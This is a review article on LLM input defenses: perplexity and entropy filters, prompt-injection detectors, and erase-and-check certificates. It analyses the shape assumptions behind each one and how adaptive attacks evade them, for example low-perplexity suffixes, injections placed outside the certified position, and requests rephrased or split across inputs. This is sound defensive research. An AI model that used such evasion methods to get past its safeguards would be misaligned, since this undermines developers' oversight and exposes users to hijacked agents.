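# Hidden Assumptions About Attack Shape in AI Input Defenses

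## How input defenses work and what they assume about attacks

An input defense is a check or transformation that an application runs on text before a language model acts on it. Developers use them because language models follow instructions written in ordinary language, and some of those instructions come from people who want the model to misbehave. Some defenses block text that looks like an attack, and others reword the text so that an attack inside it stops working. Both kinds rely on the designer's idea of what an attack looks like, which usually covers only part of what an attacker could write.

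### How text reaches the model

The model behind a chatbot receives a longer document than the user sees, which the application assembles from several sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, describes this input as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. The model's earlier replies also have a role. When the model calls a tool, such as a program that fetches a web page or runs code, the application adds the result as a "tool" message and runs the model again. Many applications also search a store of documents and add whatever seems relevant to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software then converts all of this text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word.

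The roles are supposed to determine whose instructions take priority. In OpenAI's ordering, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, and tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. But this ordering describes how models should behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document that sets it out. The US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes many of these applications' weaknesses to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. A sentence in a retrieved email arrives as tokens, just as the developer's instructions do, and the model may follow it.

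Attackers exploit this in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in material the model reads, to divert it from the task its user or developer set. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that compete with the developer's. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a document or web page that the model will read later, and the user is often the victim. The part of the input that carries the attacker's instruction is called the payload.

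Whether a sentence is a payload can depend on things outside the sentence. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user asked an agent, a model that acts through tools, to summarize the document, the agent should report that line without acting on it. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same line would be a legitimate order. Few input defenses receive the user's request. Of the fifteen detectors tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), only one could take it as an input. The others have to judge the text by itself, which pushes their designers to rely on surface features: how the text reads, which phrases it contains, and where it appears.

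### Where the defense sits and how to score it

A detector, which labels text as an attack or as harmless, takes fewer resources to deploy than any other input defense. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes it as a gateway that takes in one string of text and typically gives it a score. The application blocks text that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the model unchanged. The detector described in the paper keeps no memory of earlier inputs and never sees what the model does next. The gateway stands between the user and the model in a chatbot, and in an agent it can also stand between the tools and the model. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context window, the text the model can see at one time.

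A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal, and it usually describes the whole system. An attack that the detector misses may still fail to influence the model, so a system can have a low attack success rate even if its detector misses many attacks.

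A detector can block a much larger share of tasks than the share of harmless outputs it flags. When it flags a harmless tool output, the application either drops the output or stops to ask a human, and Liu counts the task as blocked in both cases. One detector, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a tool's bare confirmation that a password had been updated. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, a simulated set of office, travel and banking tools for testing agents. It would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks, because each task involves about three and a half outputs on average and one flag is enough to block the task.

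### Three places where an assumption can hide

A defense makes a shape assumption when it relies on every attack having a particular form or means of delivery, whether or not that assumption is stated. A threat model, by contrast, is a description of what the attacker can do, knows and wants. In Liu's threat model, the attacker can write part of what a tool returns, in any language, length or wording, but can't change the user's request or the detector. A defense with a careful threat model like this one can still depend on an unstated shape assumption.

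In some defenses, the assumption is part of how the method defines an attack. A keyword filter defines an attack as text that matches a pattern on a list, so anyone who reads the list can see what the filter will miss. The keyword filter that Shire and Kim included as a reference point found 3.5% of the attacks in their ordinary test data and raised no false alarms.

An assumption is harder to see when it comes from training data, because a trained classifier has no written definition to inspect. The classifier learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless text in its examples, and if those attacks all share one form, it can rely on that form. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and coding answers, some with planted instructions. Liu set PIGuard's threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs. At that threshold, PIGuard caught 95.1%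 of BIPIA attacks whose text was not in its training data, but only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo.

Liu also separated the effect of an attack's wording from that of its form. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another collection, InjecAgent, but as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the tool outputs of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those carrying a new one. Only nine instructions were new, so the gap between those figures means little, but a detector that had learned to recognize the instructions themselves should have done clearly better on the ones in its training data.

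The test set can then hide the problem from the defense's developers. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, but one generator produced both, and both go into the same kinds of document. Using only the test half therefore lowered PIGuard's score only from 97.9% to 95.1%. Such a split is standard practice in machine learning, but it also misled buyers. Liu recounts that a 2025 comparison of nine open detectors by Mozilla.ai relied on BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection.

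Chang and colleagues, who sort prompt injections along nine dimensions, warn that even a benchmark with thousands of entries may vary the attack in only a few ways. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that a real indirect injection sits inside a host document, so a test that gives the detector only the bare instruction does not measure how well it detects such attacks.

### Assumptions that were false and assumptions that expired

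Some assumptions about attack shape are false from the start, while others can become false as attackers adapt. A filter that blocks gibberish could involve either kind, depending on its purpose. If it is meant to stop jailbreaks in general, its assumption is already false, because people also write jailbreaks as fluent role-play, which NIST lists among the standard manual methods. If it is meant to stop strings that a search program assembles token by token, the assumption is sound as long as attackers have no reason to want readable text. Widespread use of such filters gives them a reason, and NIST notes that attackers can make a search favor unsurprising text.

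The assumption that attacks use familiar wording still seems to hold on the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) confirmed 15,387 planted instructions, most from an archive of 1.2 billion web addresses. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, so a phrase list would work well against them. The evidence is partly circular, though, because the researchers found their candidates by searching for 3,963 known phrases and would have missed any injection that used none of them.

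Google ran a similar search in 2026 and also found little sophistication. Google attributed this to weak incentives, since injection had seemed exotic and difficult, and the targeted AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even when an attack got through. Google expects that to change as the systems become more capable and attackers automate their work. It measured a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. A widely used detector also changes attackers' incentives, because it gives them a reason to drop whatever it blocks.

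The two kinds of failure need different tests. A static test, which uses a fixed collection of attacks, can expose an assumption that was false from the start if the collection is varied enough. But an assumption that holds only while attackers have no reason to break it can pass every static test. Exposing it takes an adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted for the particular defense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

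### Why defenders accept a narrow target

Defenses are often narrow because attacks can be so rare that even a low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than detections. Suppose an application receives 100,000 inputs, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector catches 9 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless inputs, which is about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 112 is real.

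The general rule gives the precision of a detector, the share of its alarms that are real. If a fraction *p* of inputs are attacks, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false positive rate, then

precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When *p* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on *F*. Raising the detection rate in the example from 90% to 100% catches one more attack and removes no false alarms. For even half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless inputs. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate must be.

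The real rate may be even lower than ten attacks in 100,000. In the web archive, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or fewer than one address in 100,000. That is a minimum, for the reason already given, and an agent that reads the inbox of someone worth attacking may encounter far more. Attacks make up a much larger share of test sets. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that search the records of agents' actions for signs of compromise. Where a test set mixed normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of it. These detectors check what an agent did rather than what it is about to read, but the same formula applies. For an input detector, Shire and Kim calculated that precision would fall from 0.893 when one input in ten is an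 attack to 0.070 when one in a thousand is.

A defense can cut its false positive rate by orders of magnitude by flagging only a narrow feature that harmless text almost never has. A detector that caught only five of the ten attacks but raised just one false alarm would leave its operator six alarms to read instead of a thousand, and many operators would accept that tradeoff.

A broad target such as "text that tells the model to do something" also matches manuals, ordinary email and articles about security. A naive web search by Google found mostly harmless material, much of it educational writing about prompt injection. The detector whose precision fell to 0.070 in Shire and Kim's calculation had scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines detection rate and precision. It still flagged 31% of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. A narrow target can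 also cause false alarms if the feature it looks for is common in harmless text. Shire and Kim's keyword filter missed almost every attack, yet it flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in their stress test.

Defenders have other reasons to assume that attacks take a particular shape. Simple checks are fast. Khodayari and colleagues chose phrase matching because trained detectors would have cost too much to run on more than a billion pages. Defenders also need a definite shape to offer a certificate, which is a proof that a defense handles every attack in a defined set.

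Seven shape assumptions recur in input defenses from 2023 onward, and one defense may make several of them at once.

| Assumption | What the defense expects |
|---|---|
| Gibberish | Attack text looks like a random or very surprising string of tokens |
| One block | The attacker's text forms a single unbroken piece |
| Fixed place | The attack sits at a predictable position in the input |
| One language and ordinary spelling | The attack uses the language and spelling that the designers had in mind |
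| Familiar wording | The attack resembles known attacks in its phrasing and setting |
| Visible effect on the model | Reading the attack changes the model's behavior or internal activity in a measurable way |
| Whole attack in one short input | One input, short enough to check in a single pass, holds the complete instruction |

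## Filters that look for gibberish, from 2023

Before the summer of 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, and automatic methods rarely worked. That July, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) showed that a search program could find adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens added to the end of a forbidden request. It also showed that suffixes found on small open models worked on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

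The suffixes looked like nonsense, with words run together and stray brackets between them. The program that chose them scored each candidate by how likely the model was to comply, and nothing in the score rewarded grammar or meaning. Since far more token strings are meaningless than meaningful, the search usually ended on a meaningless one.

Defenders could easily measure how strange a prompt was. Language models assign a probability to every token they process, so a filter could use those probabilities to flag text too strange to be an ordinary request. The filter didn't need to be trained on examples of attacks.

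### How the filters measure strangeness

Before each token, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The surprise of the token that does come is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and a token with a probability of one in 10,000 has a surprise of 9.2. Perplexity averages the surprise over a text and then reverses the logarithm. For a text *x* of *t* tokens,

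PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*t*) · Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁*, …, *xᵢ₋₁*) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters based on this formula. One computes a single perplexity for the whole prompt and flags the prompt if the result is above a threshold. The other cuts the prompt into consecutive windows, ten tokens long in the main test, and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity is above a threshold.

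The windows are there because an average over the whole prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens of ordinary text with an average surprise of 3, followed by a 20-token suffix with an average surprise of 9. The ordinary text alone has a perplexity of e³, or about 20. For the whole prompt, the average surprise is (200 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 220, or about 3.55, which gives a perplexity of about 35. Plenty of harmless prompts score higher. A window that covers only the suffix has a perplexity of e⁹, or about 8,100. With 1,000 tokens of ordinary text instead of 200, the perplexity of the whole prompt drops to about 23, while that of the window stays the same.

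The windowed filter also relies on an assumption about how long the gibberish will be, because the window has to suit that length. A window much longer than the suffix dilutes it, as averaging over the whole prompt does. If the window is very short, one rare name can push it over the threshold. Jain and colleagues found that ten tokens worked best on average across the suffix lengths they tried. Later researchers, working with other models and attacks, found best lengths ranging from one token to 20.

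Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest value in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests written in plain English, so neither filter flags any of those requests. The model should refuse them, and the filter only has to catch the suffix that would stop it from refusing. In tests on five open models, the windowed filter caught every prompt with an ordinary adversarial suffix, and the whole-prompt filter missed 1% of them on one model and none on the others.

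### False alarms on ordinary text

The filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% of prompts across the five models, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The highest rate was 16%, for the windowed filter on the Guanaco model. Jain and colleagues called the loss of one harmless query in ten "untenable" and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses instead of discarding them.

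Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, examined which harmless prompts a perplexity filter might flag as attacks. They used GPT-2, a small older model, to compute the perplexity of about 175,000 harmless prompts and 1,407 attack prompts produced by Zou and colleagues' search program. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These harmless prompts included single words and short phrases, text in languages other than English, misspelled English, mathematics, program code and strings of unusual symbols.

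Many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity scores were very short, whereas an attack has to contain a complete request and a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. The classifier scored 94.2% on F2, a measure like F1 that gives more weight to the detection rate than to precision, while a simple perplexity threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2%. The classifier also caught 355 of the 359 working machine-made attacks in the test set. The improvement came from a further assumption about attack shape, that an attack is long as well as strange.

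Developers can still install filters of this kind. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library of safety checks for language model applications, offers one threshold that combines length with perplexity and another for the perplexity of a prompt's beginning and end. The library computes perplexity with a version of GPT-2, according to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* explains the check: "Typically jailbreak attempts result in higher perplexity."

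### Jailbreaks that were never gibberish

Alon and Kamfonas had already shown in 2023 that this statement is too broad. Besides the machine-made attacks, they collected 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4. These had perplexities similar to ordinary text, and the classifier missed all 23 in the test set. Alon and Kamfonas reported this and claimed only to detect machine-made suffixes, so the mistake is installing such a filter against jailbreaks in general.

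Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) showed the same thing on a larger scale in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested six defenses on six open models. The perplexity filter flagged none of its 3,000 test records. This was almost inevitable, because they had defined the jailbreaks in their study as fluent text with ordinary perplexity. Still, the prompts were already public, and nobody had tuned them to get past a particular defense.

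The assumption that attacks look like gibberish described what search programs produced in 2023 much better. Whether it stayed accurate depended on how hard it was for attackers to make those attacks look less like gibberish.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Jain and colleagues tested this by giving the search program a second goal, low perplexity, and varying its weight. With a modest weight, almost all the attacks got past the whole-prompt filter, and about 20% got past the windowed one. But the search program could not satisfy both goals at once, and the model complied with these attacks about as often as it did with no suffix at all. Suffix length also mattered. At the best length tested, the attacks had an average success rate of 52%, measured without the filter, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter.

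They took this as encouraging, partly because, they argued, a defense is valuable if it makes an attack require much more computation, even if it can be broken in principle. The search already required 100,000 to a million times more computation than comparable attacks on image classifiers. They gave the attacker the same budget that Zou and colleagues had used, 513,000 model evaluations, and limited their conclusion to "currently available optimizers."

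An attacker didn't need a better optimizer to get past a perplexity filter. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, trained three models never to write the word "purple", so that anyone could tell whether an attack had succeeded. They then added several input defenses, including a perplexity filter of the kind Alon and Kamfonas had proposed. With that filter in place, no ordinary adversarial suffix succeeded on any of the models. When the attacker took the filter into account, the defended system stopped 0% of attacks on a version of Llama, 6.7% on Vicuna and 24.2% on Llama-2-chat.

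The adapted attacks violated the assumption that a prompt containing gibberish has a high perplexity overall. Almost all of them had a lower perplexity than any of the prompts without a suffix, so a stricter threshold would have flagged the harmless prompts first. Kim and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the system, which is more than many real attackers have. They also tested a filter that scores the whole prompt, so their results don't show how a windowed filter would have performed. But they do show the limits of the earlier test, in which Jain and colleagues found that one way of adapting took a lot of computation. A reader could easily have concluded from that test that adapting takes a lot of computation in general.

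Later search programs produced attacks that read so much like ordinary prose that *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) called perplexity "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy." The filters had helped to create that constraint. In one test in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), perplexity barely separated planted documents from clean ones, with an AUC of 0.548. AUC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

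### Google's tests on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examined the filter as a defense against indirect prompt injection. They expect it to work only on attacks that people cannot read as language. They also warn that there may be no single threshold or window length that suits every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. This is a serious drawback for an assistant that reads email, where web addresses are common.

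The filter worked well against an attack that produces strings of unrelated tokens. It caught 75% of the malicious emails aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash without flagging any harmless ones, and 68% of those aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro at a false positive rate of 1%. In a comparison of window lengths, 20 tokens worked best, with a detection rate of about 90% at the same 1% false positive rate.

The overall protection was still poor, because an attacker can choose a different kind of attack. Shi and colleagues put the filter in front of Gemini 2.0, again with a 1% false positive rate, and used attacks developed against the model with no defense. The best one succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of their three attack methods produce natural language with no marked jumps in perplexity, so it wasn't necessary to adapt them to the filter.

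Training the model can also make a gibberish filter less useful. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of injections and then ran fresh attacks against it. In a test with calendar events, the success rate of the attack that produces unrelated tokens fell from 98.6% on Gemini 2.0 to zero on Gemini 2.5. The success rate of the strongest natural-language attack fell only from 100% to 94.6%. A gibberish filter would have added little, since the model already resisted the attacks such a filter can recognize.

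### A filter for fluent suffixes

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tried to repair the approach so that it would work on suffixes that read well. Their detector looks at the model's uncertainty before each token arrives. The measure is entropy, the average surprise the model expects from the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

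The sum runs over every token *v* in the model's vocabulary. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty before it sees the next token, so it can be low even when the token that appears has high surprise. For example, if the model gives one token a 99% probability and another the remaining 1%, the entropy is only 0.06, but the surprise is 4.6 if the less likely token appears.

Their reasoning is that a search program has more room to work where many different tokens would sound natural. It can pick the ones that influence the model without making the text read badly. A fluent suffix may contain no single shocking token and still keep the model's uncertainty above its usual level for a long stretch. The detector adds up these small departures with a cumulative-sum rule, a method that statisticians developed in the 1950s for noticing lasting changes in a series of measurements. It works as follows:

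1. The detector measures the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that come before the user's message. It takes the median as the normal level and estimates the normal spread from the typical distance to that median.
2. For each token of the user's message, it subtracts the normal level from the entropy and divides by the normal spread. The result, *Z*, is positive when the model is more uncertain than usual.
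3. It keeps a running total *W* that starts at zero. At each token it adds *Z* and subtracts a fixed allowance *k*, and if the total would become negative it resets it to zero. In symbols, *Wₜ* = max(0, *Wₜ₋₁* + *Zₜ* − *k*). In the main tests *k* is zero.
4. If *W* reaches a threshold *h*, it raises an alarm. The token after the last reset is its estimate of where the suffix begins.

Suppose *h* is 3.5 and the first six values of *Z* are 0.5, −1, 1, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.9. The total goes to 0.5, resets to zero, and rises through 1, 1.8 and 3 to 3.9, which sets off the alarm at the sixth token. The estimated start is the third token. A single jump of 3 followed by three values of −1 would not set off the alarm, because the total would peak at 3 and fall back to zero. One odd word can set off a filter with a short window, but this rule raises an alarm only after a sustained rise or a very large jump.

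### How much the repair improved

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six open models. For each model, they used 1,012 attacks from five families of search method and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that their perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. This matching made whole-prompt perplexity useless, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.51. On LLaMA-2-7B, the new detector had an F1 of 0.82, against 0.74 for the best windowed filter.

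When half the prompts are attacks, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a detection rate of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The windowed filter scored 0.07 above this baseline, and the new detector scored 0.15 above it. The new detector's advantage over the filter was largest on LLaMA-2-7B, while the two methods were practically tied on Vicuna-7B.

A further test on LLaMA-2-7B suggests that the improvement owes little to entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied both the cumulative sum and a one-token window to surprise, the quantity behind the old filters, as well as to entropy. These are the F1 scores:

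| | Surprise | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| One-token window | 0.734 | 0.699 |

Adding up the departures improved detection with both entropy and surprise. Surprise worked better, but the method kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. The fluent suffixes therefore still contained the old signal, but it was spread too thinly for a windowed filter to detect.

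The detector would still raise too many false alarms to block prompts by itself. At its best threshold on LLaMA-2-7B, about four alarms in five were real, but half the prompts in that test were attacks. If attacks made up one prompt in a hundred, only about one alarm in 26 would be real, by the precision formula from the previous section.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose running the detector before a slower classifier, LLaMA Guard, which judges whether the content of a prompt is unsafe. Only prompts that the detector flags go on to LLaMA Guard. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 34% of the calls to the second, with no loss in F1. But all the attacks in this stream were suffixes, so the test did not show whether the detector would miss other kinds. A jailbreak written by a person may not raise the entropy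 enough to be flagged, and it would then never reach LLaMA Guard, which might have recognized its content as unsafe.

### What the repair still assumes

In an appendix, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested whether the detector works on unfamiliar attacks. They left out one family of attacks at a time, set the threshold using the other families and the harmless prompts, and tested on the family left out. With the main experiment's settings, the average F1 was 0.47 for the new detector and 0.48 for the windowed filter. With *k* at −0.5, a more sensitive setting, the average was 0.51 for the new detector and 0.48 for the windowed filter.

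These scores are not comparable with the earlier 0.82, because each test had only 100 to 312 attacks alongside the harmless prompts, and a smaller share of attacks lowers precision. AUC does not depend on that share, and at the more sensitive setting it was 0.90 for the new detector and 0.89 for the windowed filter. Although the comparison somewhat favors the windowed filter, which used its best window length in every test, the new detector's clear advantage from the main experiment had almost disappeared.

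The more sensitive setting also gives longer prompts higher scores. With *k* at −0.5, the running total gains half a point at every token even if entropy stays at the normal level. Every attack prompt has a suffix added to its request, and the harmless prompts were matched for perplexity, not length, so some of the small lead may come from length.

All five families also place their attack text at the end. The paper's formal definition of the problem requires this, because it treats a harmless message as a task and an adversarial message as a task followed by a suffix. Leaving out one family shows how the detector handles a new way of writing suffixes, but not how it handles attacks that take another form.

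Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector no longer requires attacks to be gibberish. Its cumulative sum could respond to a stretch of high entropy anywhere in the message, because the baseline comes from the system prompt. Whether it would do so reliably is unknown, because they set the threshold and measured accuracy only on suffixes. They leave attacks at the start of a prompt and injections in retrieved documents for future work.

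## Defenses that expect attack text in one block or one place, from 2023

Two defenses from 2023, erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, came with mathematical guarantees against adversarial suffixes. Both guarantees depend on where the attacker's text sits, and SmoothLLM's also depends on how easily small changes to that text make the attack fail. Neither depends on how the suffix reads, so fluency alone doesn't exclude a suffix.

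Image recognition offers the clearest example of why an attack's arrangement matters so much. Researchers in that field had already worked out how a defender benefits when the attack has to stay in one piece.

### What contiguity buys in images

An adversarial patch is a small region of a picture, such as a sticker on a stop sign, in which an attacker can change the pixels in any way. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, built a classifier that can often prove that no patch of a given size would change its answer. For pictures 32 pixels wide, it works as follows:

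1. A neural network looks at a vertical band 4 columns wide, with the rest of the picture blanked out, and votes on what the picture shows. It can abstain if the band contains too little information.
2. The network does the same for all 32 positions of the band, which wraps around at the edge.
3. The class with the most votes wins.

A patch 5 columns wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands. The other 24 bands contain no attacked pixels, so the attacker can't influence their votes. At worst, all 8 touched bands switch from the correct class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 16 votes. In general, if the patch is *m* columns wide and each band is *s* columns wide, the winning class is safe when its lead is at least

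2(*m* + *s* − 1)

votes, or one more if a tie would go to the rival. The classifier can check this condition for a picture without trying any attacks.

The calculation fails if the attacked pixels don't have to be next to each other. Eight single pixels spaced 4 columns apart, about a third as many as in a 5 × 5 patch, touch all 32 bands. The attacker can then influence every vote, so no lead is large enough.

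Certificates against scattered pixels also exist. One method shows the network a few randomly chosen pixels instead of a band, but isolated pixels are much less useful to a network than the same number side by side. Random pixels are also more likely to hit a patch. In Levine and Feizi's example, four random pixels from an 8 × 8 picture have a 46% chance of including part of a 3 × 3 patch, while a 2 × 2 block has a 25% chance. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the band method classified 57.6% of test pictures correctly with a proof that no 5 × 5 patch could change the answer. The best earlier certificate for patches reached 30.3%, and the scattered-pixel method also did much worse than the band method.

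Levine and Feizi warn that the proof covers only patches. When they tried an attack that slightly alters every pixel, their classifier did somewhat worse than an undefended one. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) makes a related objection about medical images, where disturbances can be irregular or spread over several regions.

### How erase-and-check works

Feizi also helped develop a certificate for text, described in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). The method builds on an ordinary safety filter, a program that labels a request as harmful or safe. Such a filter may recognize a harmful request by itself but miss it when a suffix follows. In one test, 20-token suffixes made a small trained filter label every harmful prompt as safe.

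Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter repeatedly:

1. The filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The procedure removes the last token and the filter checks what is left. It then does the same without the last two tokens, the last three, and so on up to a maximum of *d*.
3. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure labels the prompt as harmful. Otherwise it labels the prompt as safe.

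The attacks it covers form an exactly defined set. For a harmful request *P* and a maximum suffix length *l*,

SuffixTM(*P*, *l*) = { *P* + *α* : |*α*| ≤ *l* }

Here *α* is any sequence of tokens, |*α*| is its length, and the plus sign means *α* follows *P*. The certificate holds whenever *l* is at most *d*.

The proof is short. Suppose the attacker adds 13 tokens and *d* is 20. After 13 erasures, exactly the original request remains, and the filter sees it as if there had been no attack. If the filter flags the original, the procedure flags the attacked version. Therefore

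Pr(erase-and-check flags *P* + *α*) ≥ Pr(the filter flags *P*)

for every *α* of up to *d* tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and 20 erasures deal with all of them. Nobody needs to run an attack to measure the guaranteed detection rate, either. It is at least the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests.

One flagged version is enough to label the whole prompt harmful, whereas the image classifier needed a large majority. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the erased versions could certify suffixes of at most half the maximum erase length. They can rely on a single flag because they guarantee only that an attack won't make a harmful prompt look safe. They don't protect against someone making a safe prompt look harmful, because a user would gain nothing from having their own request refused. That reasoning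 is weaker for documents and web pages, because whoever wrote them might want to stop someone else's agent from finishing its task.

### Detection and false alarms

With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92% on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. In suffix mode, with up to 20 tokens erased, the procedure labeled 97% of 520 safe prompts correctly. Kumar and colleagues also trained a smaller filter based on DistilBERT, which detected all 120 harmful requests in its test set and labeled 98% of safe prompts correctly.

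Erasing can create false alarms because a harmless sentence may begin like a harmful one. For example, erasing words from the end of "How do I steal the show at a wedding?" eventually leaves "How do I steal". To reduce these false alarms, Kumar and colleagues included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short and incomplete.

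The safe prompts came from ChatGPT, averaged about 15 tokens and never exceeded 33, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of how the defense would handle a long pasted email. When attacks are rare, even a 3% false positive rate means most alarms are false.

### The price of letting the attacker choose the place

Suffix mode assumes that the added text is in one block and that the block is at the end. Kumar and colleagues also describe two modes that relax these assumptions. Insertion mode lets the block sit anywhere, so the procedure has to try erasing every possible block. Infusion mode lets the attacker scatter the tokens, so it has to try every possible subset. For an input of 50 tokens with up to 20 erased, the numbers of shortened versions to check are:

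| Mode | Where the added tokens can be | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | One block at the end | 20 |
| Insertion | One block anywhere | 810 |
| Infusion | Any positions | About 10¹⁴ |

In insertion mode, a block of one token can sit in 50 places, a block of two in 49, and so on down to 31 for a block of 20, for a total of 810. In infusion mode, the total is the number of ways to choose between 1 and 20 tokens out of 50. Checking them all at a thousand per second would take about 3,600 years.

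Dropping the assumption that attack text sits in a fixed place therefore multiplies the work by about 40, which a fast filter can handle. In insertion mode, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt with up to 30 tokens erased. Also dropping the assumption that the text forms a single block multiplies the work by more than 100 billion. Even allowing just two separate blocks of up to 20 tokens would require about 200,000 checks on the same 50-token input.

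In infusion mode, Kumar and colleagues could certify their defense against only a few scattered tokens. On prompts averaging about 14 tokens, DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds per prompt when the procedure erased up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four, and 28.11 seconds for up to six. With Llama 2, they erased at most three tokens.

More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If every check had an independent 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless text, 20 checks would produce a false alarm on about 2% of harmless prompts, and 810 checks on about 56%. The actual increase is smaller because checks of overlapping texts tend to make the same mistakes. But Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts still fell faster in insertion mode than in suffix mode.

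In 2023 there was little pressure to spend the extra computation needed for the widest guarantee, which covered attacks in infusion mode. Kumar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no such attacks, and that they included the mode to show that their method could handle threats that might appear later. The assumption that attacks come in one block therefore accurately described known attacks, and the paper stated it openly.

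### What the certificate leaves out

An attacker can leave the certified set by adding more than *d* tokens. A defender can raise *d* in response, but this requires more checks and causes more false alarms. In suffix mode, text added anywhere except the end is also outside the set, even if it is only one token.

Rewritten requests are harder to defend against because the proof needs the full original request to be present, so that erasing the right tokens can recover it. If the attacker rephrases the request as a scene in a story or splits it across several inputs, erasing tokens from one input doesn't recover the original. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work.

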